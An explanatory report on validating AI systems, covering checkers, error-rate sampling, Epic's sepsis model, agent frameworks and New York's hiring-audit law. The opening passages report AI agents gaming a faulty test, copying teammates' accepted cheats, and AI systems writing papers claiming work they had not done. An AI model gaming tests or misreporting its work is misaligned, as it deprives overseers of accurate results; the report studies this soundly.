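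When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The tendency partly carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty. On that problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file.

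Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid gave single agents an empty file and one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A manager who tells an agent that its report will be accepted once the automatic checks pass may be giving it a similar hint.

In the experiment most relevant to checking, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the file.

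Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may not behave the same way, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody knows how often a first cheat arises in a real company, or whether agents that summarise benefit claims would copy each other's shortcuts.

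Still, an organisation can take some easy precautions. If ten agents read the same shared file and agree, their agreement may count as only one opinion. The checker should start in a new session, without the history of the agents it is checking. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference on the second problem shrank from 70% versus 32% to 39% versus 32%. It probably also helps to remove rejected work from the shared file and post a warning explaining what was wrong with it.

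### The case for AI checkers

AI checkers can still be useful. The benefits office's two reviewers have 50 seconds for each summary, which isn't enough time to read the case file. An AI checker could compare all 1,000 summaries with the full files every day, at a cost that would pay for very little of a person's time. Because it can read the whole file, it might also find omissions, which the reviewers mostly missed.

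An AI reviewer doesn't get tired either, and it can apply the same list of questions to the last summary as to the first. It isn't always consistent, though. Lijo's AI reviewer checked fewer figures when told that errors were rare. In the Carnegie Mellon test, GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times. Repeating judgments can reduce the effect of random variation, but it would be hard to justify with human judges. About 114 of the 135 papers failed on scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the systems hadn't done. Some of the papers' figures contradicted the systems' own logs. A person could have found these faults too, but only by reading a huge number of logs.

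People also make the same errors as each other. Two caseworkers who took the same training may misread the same rule, and the dermatology physicians who saw a wrong answer from CORA often adopted it. The fair comparison for an imperfect AI checker is the check the office can afford.

An AI checker is probably best used in addition to human reviewers. If it catches 70% of the office's 30 daily errors, 9 remain. If the reviewers then catch 60% of those, between three and four get through, compared with 12 under human review alone. This assumes that people do no worse on the errors the AI missed, which may be optimistic, because those are the hard ones. It also assumes that they keep checking as carefully as before. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knew that only 0.9% of summaries were still wrong would spend about 18 seconds on each and catch very little.

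An organisation can make an AI checker more independent by changing the checker's task, which looks more promising than switching to another brand. A checker that sees only the finished summary can judge little except whether it sounds right. A checker given the case file can list the facts that matter before it sees the summary, then compare the two. To check Shah's figure, it could count the rows that went into the average and compare the count with the 96 repairs in the database. That check would have exposed the skipped repairs even if the same model had done it. To find out how often the checker is wrong, the office still needs to send some of its verdicts to people who can establish the right answer.

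### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the most capable models have begun to let outsiders examine them from within. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous in one respect, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), described agreements with four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though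 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR's staff seem to have broader access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has given access to more evaluators. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, but it could still matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful once customers are using it. METR does seem willing to publish awkward findings. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and argues that this undermines the company's decision that its new model had not crossed a risk threshold.

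## How is a system in use validated, step by step?

Even an independent validator needs a method that others can repeat. The benefits office produces 1,000 AI-written case summaries a day, and the 3% rate of serious errors is so far only an assumption. Finding the real rate would take two experienced caseworkers about four weeks of comparing summaries with case files.

### One validation from start to finish

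The office first writes down the system's intended use, which is to draft summaries of benefit claims from the documents in each claimant's file, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. If another team later uses the summaries to choose whom to investigate for fraud, this validation won't cover that use.

The office then defines an error as a false statement or a missing fact that could change the decision or the payment. A misspelt street name doesn't count. The office needs to settle the definition before anyone sees results, because it can greatly change the answer, as it did in Fox and colleagues' test of AI scribes.

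The office also has to set the pass mark first. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025), a guide for police forces, recommends comparing a generative tool with whoever does the task now, rather than expecting perfection. Suppose 4% of caseworkers' own summaries, scored the same way, had serious errors. The office decides to use the system only for types of claim where it can be reasonably sure the rate is below 4%.

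Next, the office draws 400 summaries at random from the 20,000 that the system writes in four weeks. A sample of summaries that people had complained about would make the system look worse than it is, and the vendor's demonstration files would probably make it look better. The College of Policing tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. The office keeps each draft exactly as the system wrote it, because reviewers' corrections would hide some of the errors. (It could score the approved versions too, which would measure the system and the reviewers together.)

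The caseworkers now build the *reference standard*, the best available answer against which to score each output. Each of them reads the file and lists the facts that matter, and only then opens the summary. Neither belongs to the team that bought the system, and neither sees the other's marks. Their scores come out like this:

| | Second caseworker: serious error | Second caseworker: no serious error |
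|---|---|---|
| **First caseworker: serious error** | 10 | 6 |
| **First caseworker: no serious error** | 4 | 380 |

The two caseworkers agreed on 390 of the 400 summaries, or 97.5%, but most of that agreement could be chance. The first flagged 4% and the second 3.5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.04 × 0.035 + 0.96 × 0.965, or 92.8%. The κ formula that Goel and colleagues adapted to compare AI models gives (0.975 − 0.928) ÷ (1 − 0.928), or about 0.65, which is decent but far from perfect. Of the 20 summaries that at least one caseworker flagged, both flagged only 10.

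A third caseworker rules on the ten disagreements and decides that two are serious errors, which makes 12 in total. If κ had been much lower, the office would have needed to rewrite its definition and score a fresh sample. Even a high κ doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because two people who misunderstand the same benefit rule can agree and both be wrong.

Twelve errors in 400 is 3%, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), gives √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400), or 0.85 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of 1.3% to 4.7%. This method is unreliable when errors are rare, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 1.7% to 5.2%. The system may therefore be producing 17 to 52 wrong drafts a day.

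The office had also decided in advance to break the results down by type of claim:

| Type of claim | Share of workload | Sampled | Errors | Rate | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 60% | 240 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 3.6% | Use the system |
| New claims | 30% | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 1.3% to 8.3% | Score more before deciding |
| Disability claims | 10% | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26% | Go back to summaries by hand |

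The overall 3% is under the 4% limit, so a careless reader would have passed the system, and claimants with disabilities would have borne the errors. The College of Policing suggests a similar breakdown by group to find bias, and points out that the people at risk aren't always minorities in the general population. For example, an algorithm trained on domestic abuse data might work badly for male victims.

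It's important to choose the categories before scoring. If the office divided the sample into 20 types of claim afterwards, one would quite likely look bad by chance.

To learn what goes wrong with disability claims, the office might score another 160 summaries of them and find 21 errors in 200 altogether. Weighting each claim type's error rate by its share of the workload then gives an overall rate of 0.6 × 1.25% + 0.3 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 10.5%, or 2.8%. Pooling all the summaries gives 28 errors in 560, or 5%, which overstates the rate because disability claims make up over a third of the enlarged sample but only a tenth of the work.

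### How much does a clean sample prove?

Suppose the caseworkers had scored 300 renewals and found nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, they would have a 4.9% chance of drawing 300 good summaries in a row (0.99^300). Rates much above 1% would make such a run very unlikely, so 1% is a sensible upper limit. The office handles 600 renewals a day, so a 1% rate would mean six wrong summaries a day.

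The general rule, called the *rule of three*, is that after *n* outputs without an error, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 5% after 60 error-free outputs and about 0.1% after 3,000.

If the sample contains one error, the office would need about 475 cases rather than 300 to support the same 1% limit. A manager who sees one error in 300 might be tempted to discard the sample and draw another. If the true error rate is 1%, four attempts give an 18% chance of getting at least one sample with no errors, so the office should report every sample it scores.

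### Correcting an AI checker's count

Reading hundreds of case files takes a lot of staff time, so the office might have an AI checker go through all the summaries every day. The checker misses some errors and flags some good summaries, so the share it flags can differ from the true error rate. To correct for this, the office needs to test the checker on summaries that people have already scored.

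Suppose the checker flags 8% of all summaries. In the test, it caught 80% of real errors and cleared 96% of good summaries, which means it wrongly flagged 4% of them. If *p* is the true error rate, then the flagged share is:

0.08 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.04 × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives:

*p* = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

Of a day's 1,000 summaries, about 53 are wrong, and the checker flags 42 of them. It also flags 38 of the 947 good ones, so nearly half of its 80 flags are false alarms. It misses the other 11 wrong summaries.

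A small error in the 96% can change the result a lot. If that figure came from a test in which the checker cleared 192 of 200 good summaries, the true figure could plausibly be between 92.3% and 98.0%. Putting those limits into the formula gives true error rates of 0.4% and 7.7%, a range too wide to be of much use. With 2,000 good summaries in the test, the range would shrink to between 4.1% and 6.2%, leaving aside uncertainty in the 80%. When errors are rare, an office that wants to use this correction should spend most of its effort measuring false alarms.

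### When there is no single right answer

There are many good ways to summarise a file or advise a tenant, so no answer key can list them all. The benefits office therefore checked only whether the summary had a fault that could change the decision. Two very different summaries can both pass that test. For advice, experts can similarly agree beforehand on what every acceptable answer must include and what it must leave out. A letter to a tenant facing eviction might have to give the deadline for replying, and must not suggest that the tenant stop paying rent.

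To assess overall quality, the College of Policing suggests a blind comparison. If a tool turns interview transcripts into witness statements, a force can give the same transcripts to the tool and to someone who routinely does this work, then show an expert both versions in random order. Suppose the expert prefers the tool's version in 58 cases out of 100. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 67%, which includes 50%, so there may be no real difference.

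An expert may also prefer a statement because it reads well, even if it contains invented details. Having the expert mark errors against the transcript before choosing would be safer. The College mentions automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly count words shared with a human version, but wants people to review the outputs as well. Human review is wise, given how badly word counting did in Ozturk and Aydiner's tests.

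The same input can also produce a different output each time. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers in banks, recommends running the system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting the spread as well as the average. In its example, a system averages 0.88 for faithfulness to its sources over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average is above the pass mark of 0.85, but if the scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of runs would fall below it.

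An average can also hide a single disastrous output, such as one report in 20 that leaves out a party it had to name. Informa Connect therefore wants validators to report the worst cases and how often the system misses the pass mark. But even if the system passes all 20 runs of one case, its failure rate on that case could still be as high as 14%. And running each of 20 cases 20 times gives 400 runs but still tests only 20 cases.

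The scorer in such tests is often another AI model. Informa Connect argues that this scorer needs its own validation file, including a comparison with experts' scores. The same correction formula applies to it. A summary that is faithful to its sources can still be wrong, since it can copy a mistake from them.

### Silent running and outcomes analysis

Before anyone relies on a system, an organisation can run it silently alongside current practice. The system processes live cases, but nobody who makes decisions sees its outputs. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of AI that predicts sepsis after abdominal surgery, lists what a hospital can test this way: whether the data arrive in time, whether the software is reliable and fits the routine, how many alerts it would send, and how accurate it is on live patients. Tests on old records can miss delays in the data, because a blood result timestamped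 9:00 may not have reached the system until noon.

The College of Policing gives similar advice about trials on live police data. The outputs must have no effect on the public, and the force should lock the tool so that it can't change during the test.

Silent running also prevents people from acting on a system's outputs and so changing the outcomes that a validator would use to judge it. In live use, if a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. The drawback of silent running is that, if the system works, patients don't benefit from it during the test.

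*Outcomes analysis* compares outputs with what later happened. Suppose the benefits office also has a system that flags possible fraud. It flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 200 of those 500, so 40% of the flags are right. The office doesn't know how much fraud the system missed, because nobody investigated the other 9,500 claims.

To estimate how much fraud the system missed, investigators could look into 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims. If three are fraudulent, the system probably missed about 95 (1% of the 9,500 unflagged claims) and caught 200 of 295, or 68%. The sample is small, so the true share caught could plausibly be from 42% to 86%, but without those 300 investigations the office couldn't give even a rough figure.

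The College of Policing warns against using plain accuracy for rare events like these. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 97% of these claims.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and researchers outside the company began testing it on their own patients. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports one of these tests.

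That paper and several later ones found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and that its scores didn't match patients' actual risk. The *AUC*, a common measure of the first ability, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

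One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version sent the alerts, while the old one ran silently in the background for comparison. To make the hospitals comparable, the researchers worked out what score each would have to use as its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

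| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

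The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% catch rate, only 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were right. The results agree fairly well with Epic's own tests, which had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

The thresholds are the best argument for local testing. The Michigan hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Ohio's threshold of 35. At 14, though, most alerts were false. Out of 1,000 patients in Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them along with about 163 others.

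Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then (last row of the table). In Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases rather than 60%.

The result also depends on whether validators evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a typical patient in Michigan had 93 scores. A validator can count a patient as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, or can check whether each score was right. In Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues evaluated the model by patient, but 0.75 when they checked each score against whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours.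 The share of alarms that were correct fell from 13% to 3%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second better reflects the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Across the four health systems, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeated alerts.

These results may overstate the new version's performance. The researchers identified sepsis automatically, using a definition that requires doctors to have ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help to get itself counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which is some reassurance. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient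 care.

The definition may also favour the new version over the old. Epic trained the new version on the same definition the researchers used, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Publishing an unfavourable validation doesn't force users to switch. As of August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the unfavourable validations began to appear.

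Comparable field studies of generative tools are hard to find. Fox and colleagues' test of AI scribes comes close, but it covered drafts, not the notes that doctors signed. Hospitals have still adopted generative tools quickly. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals surveyed in 2024 already used generative AI within their patient records and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

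The difference is partly practical, because a hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but it can check a note only if somebody knows what the patient and doctor said. The hospital could ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep the audio of their visits, then have two clinicians score the signed notes against it. This would be slow, but it would take no longer than the benefits office's four weeks.

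### Drift and when to repeat the work

Validations go out of date because of *drift*, a change in the inputs or in the system's performance. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists causes including new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff code diagnoses.

A change in inputs can raise the error rate even if the system handles each type of case as well as before. If disability claims grew from 10% to 25% of the benefits office's work, with renewals at 50% and new claims at 25%, the overall error rate would rise from 2.8% to 4.1%. The office can detect such a shift by counting the claims of each type every week, without scoring any summaries.

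To detect a change in performance, somebody has to keep scoring outputs. Suppose the office scores 100 random summaries a month and expects three errors. If it investigates whenever it finds eight or more, it will have a false alarm in about one month in 100. But if the error rate doubles to 6%, the office has a 25% chance of noticing in any month, so on average it will take four months. Scoring 400 a month and investigating at 21 or more errors would catch the doubling in the first month about three times in four.

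Some events justify validating again without waiting for the numbers. Informa Connect lists a new version of the model, whether or not the provider announces it, and any change to the prompt or source documents. It also lists a new kind of input, an incident or near miss, a change of AI judge, and "scope creep", in which people begin to base decisions on a system approved only for drafting. An annual review is still worthwhile, but most of these events happen between reviews.

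Unannounced updates are the hardest to notice. The office could run the same 50 old cases with known answers every night and compare the results with the normal variation between runs. It would then know by morning if the summaries had suddenly become shorter or started to omit different facts.

### How many hospitals test their models?

The best figures come from an annual survey of American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their patient records in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system:

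| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Older reports give lower figures. Healthcare Dive, citing a study in Health Affairs, reported in January 2025 that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are close to the 2023 shares for "most or all". Most of the gap between that 61% and the 82% for 2024 seems to arise because the 82% includes hospitals that had tested only a few models. The improvement is that hospitals which test at all now test more of their models.

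Large differences remain between hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A small hospital may have nobody who can do the testing, and may see too few cases. A hospital with 30 sepsis patients a year would need a decade to collect 300.

These numbers probably overstate how much real validation hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the person who answered was typically the chief information officer, who may not know what each department has done; 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. The survey didn't ask how many cases a hospital had scored or what it found, so a two-week trial and a study like the one in Michigan would both count.

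TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had deployed AI from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated it. Some leaders used "validation" to mean making sure the workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment.

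*From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure. This could be true even though 79% of hospitals report some monitoring, because a hospital that monitors only one of its ten models counts towards the 79%. The survey's evaluation questions also covered only predictive models, so the answers can't show how many hospitals test their AI scribes. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI questions in this year's survey too, so newer figures should follow.

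### VITAL, a framework for validating agents

An agent is harder to validate than a sepsis score because it can reach a plausible answer through faulty steps. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a method for validating agents used to develop drugs and run clinical trials. Most of the team work for the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical research company IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing standards and interviewed 18 experts.

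One example is an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past recruitment figures. But if the information passed between them leaves out how busy the hospitals are now, the ranking will be misleading. A validator who looked only at the ranking might not notice. VITAL therefore requires validators to test the agent's whole path, including the sources it used, the tools it called and the points where a person could step in.

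The method has four layers. An organisation defines the use and its risk, puts basic controls in place, tests the agent's behaviour, and documents the evidence. The amount of work depends on a risk score:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy scores range from 1, for looking up text, to 10, for a system that changes its own behaviour over time. The other factors start at 1.0 and rise with the danger, to 1.5 for actions that are hard to reverse or explain and to 3.0 for direct effects on patient care. An agent that helps to choose between trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 30.4 ("very high"). The site-ranking agent scores 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0, or 6.9 ("moderate"). A separate rule sets a minimum category for anything that could affect which patients are eligible, however low the score.

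An organisation can't lower this initial score by promising that a person will review the output. Under VITAL, human review is a control that itself needs testing, and it is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time. Owen Price, who approved the housing department's figure in eight seconds, may have lacked at least the information.

The evidence package has ten parts:

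| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Purpose, users, permitted data and the decisions the agent may influence |
| Governance | Who approves, oversees and handles exceptions |
| Data | Where the data come from, their quality and who has access |
| Design and controls | Tools, permissions, blocked actions and when to call a person |
| Validation protocol | Tests, pass marks and triggers for repeating them, set in advance |
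| Validation evidence | Results, experts' assessments and departures from the plan |
| Traceability | What the log keeps, and for how long |
| Monitoring plan | Measures, alarm levels and control of updates |
| Outside suppliers | Every external model, tool and data source, with a fallback |
| Transparency | How an independent reviewer can see what the agent did and why |

This is a good list, and an organisation outside the drug industry could use most of it. The first part corresponds to the benefits office's statement of intended use, and the fifth and sixth to its scoring. But VITAL doesn't specify how many cases to score or what error rate to accept, so a validator would still have to do the calculations described above.

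The risk score is less reliable because Burugupalli and colleagues chose its multipliers for illustration and did not derive them from data. When they tested smaller multipliers, three of their four examples dropped a category. An organisation could therefore choose smaller multipliers to reduce its work.

VITAL has been tried only through four worked examples, two based on real AstraZeneca systems and two invented for illustration. For each, the team set out the risk and the controls, tests and evidence that VITAL would call for. They don't report error rates for any of the agents, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet established how well VITAL performs as a validation method.

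They plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. It may measure whether independent validators assign the same risk category, how long a decision takes, and what share of failures specified in advance the tests detect. They also suggest making important and trivial changes to an agent, without telling assessors which are which, to see whether they ask for more validation only for the important ones. That would be a demanding test, and even more convincing if people outside the two companies ran it.

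Untested proposals are common in this field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems, not just their models. Almost two-thirds proposed or sketched an approach instead of applying an existing one.

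## Why do governance frameworks fall short when used as checklists?

While methods such as VITAL are still untested, organisations that want guidance often start from a general framework for managing AI risk. Two of the best known are one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Both list sensible measures, many of which a careful benefits office would take anyway. But the office could tick off every item in either framework without knowing how often its system is wrong.

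### What the frameworks ask for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. In the benefits office, *Govern* would cover who answers for the summary system and under what policies. *Map* would cover what the system is for and whom its mistakes could hurt. *Measure* would include scoring the 400 summaries, and *Manage* would include the decision to go back to writing disability summaries by hand. NIST lists 72 outcomes under the four functions, including that people other than the system's front-line developers take part in regular assessments, and that someone has the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that isn't working as intended.

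A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. (NIST is revising the framework and will then update the Playbook.) Even so, the outcomes are easy to turn into a checklist, because NIST wrote them as true-or-false statements, such as "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A compliance team can paste all 72 into a spreadsheet and quickly mark each one yes or no.

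ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation decides how to use AI and checks that people follow its decisions. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain in writing which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Unlike with NIST's framework, an organisation can be certified against the standard. An outside body examines the management system and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

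The certificate covers the management system, not the correctness of anything the AI produces. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), from a firm that audits AI, notes that certification depends directly on governance controls such as AI policies and internal organisation. Suppose the benefits office's written procedure is to score 20 summaries a year, and the office follows it. If 3% of summaries contained errors, a sample of 20 would contain no errors more than half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A good certification auditor might object that 20 is too few, because the standard calls for methods that give valid results. But the standard doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so the auditor would be relying on personal judgement.

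Ozturk and Aydiner similarly criticise governance frameworks and AI laws for mostly specifying what an organisation must be able to show, while leaving open how to connect a generated claim to evidence that a reviewer can inspect. An office could therefore be certified and still be unable to explain one claimant's summary.

### Who decides whether the rule applies?

New York City's Local Law 144 gives researchers an unusually good chance to see what a short list of requirements achieves. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool.

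The auditor's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish their ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

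In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). About 95% of the employers had no audit report that the students could find, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether they were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and the law might cover only one of them because of how each describes its hiring process.

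Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't the kind the law covers. Others may have used no such tool, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing report can't be counted as a violation.

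Employers' freedom to decide also affects which results the public sees. In the reports the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, and those in the audit business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues think their own figures are what one would expect if employers publish mainly favorable results, though the figures don't prove that employers do this.

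The city has a similar problem with its own AI. City & State (2026) reports that New York relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the latest annual report, but agencies may be using more AI or disclosing more of the tools they already had.

### What a "yes" can hide

A yes-or-no item records whether a step took place, but not how well it was done. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. For each one, the employer or vendor could truthfully tick "bias audit completed".

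Some of these audits are close to meaningless. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In the worst examples, the auditor invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Random scores average about the same for every group, so the tool gets a good ratio however it treats real applicants.

Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published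 audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. If the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same way as the others, the figure would be 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that many readers will take as confirmation that the tool is fair.

Readers also can't easily tell whose applicants an audit covers. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

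City officials who checked the audits seem to have had the same trouble with "yes" answers. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's AI hiring law, reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, and one company may account for several. The state comptroller, whose office published the state audit in December 2025, called the city's enforcement ineffective.

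Enforcement depended mostly on complaints, and few people complained. When the state auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, because people can learn so little about which employers the law covers.

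The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the problems the state auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper describes the findings in much the same way.

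### Who can act on a bad answer?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of hiring tools but doesn't require a good result. If a careful auditor finds that a tool selects Black applicants at 60% of the rate for white applicants, the employer can keep using the tool under this law.
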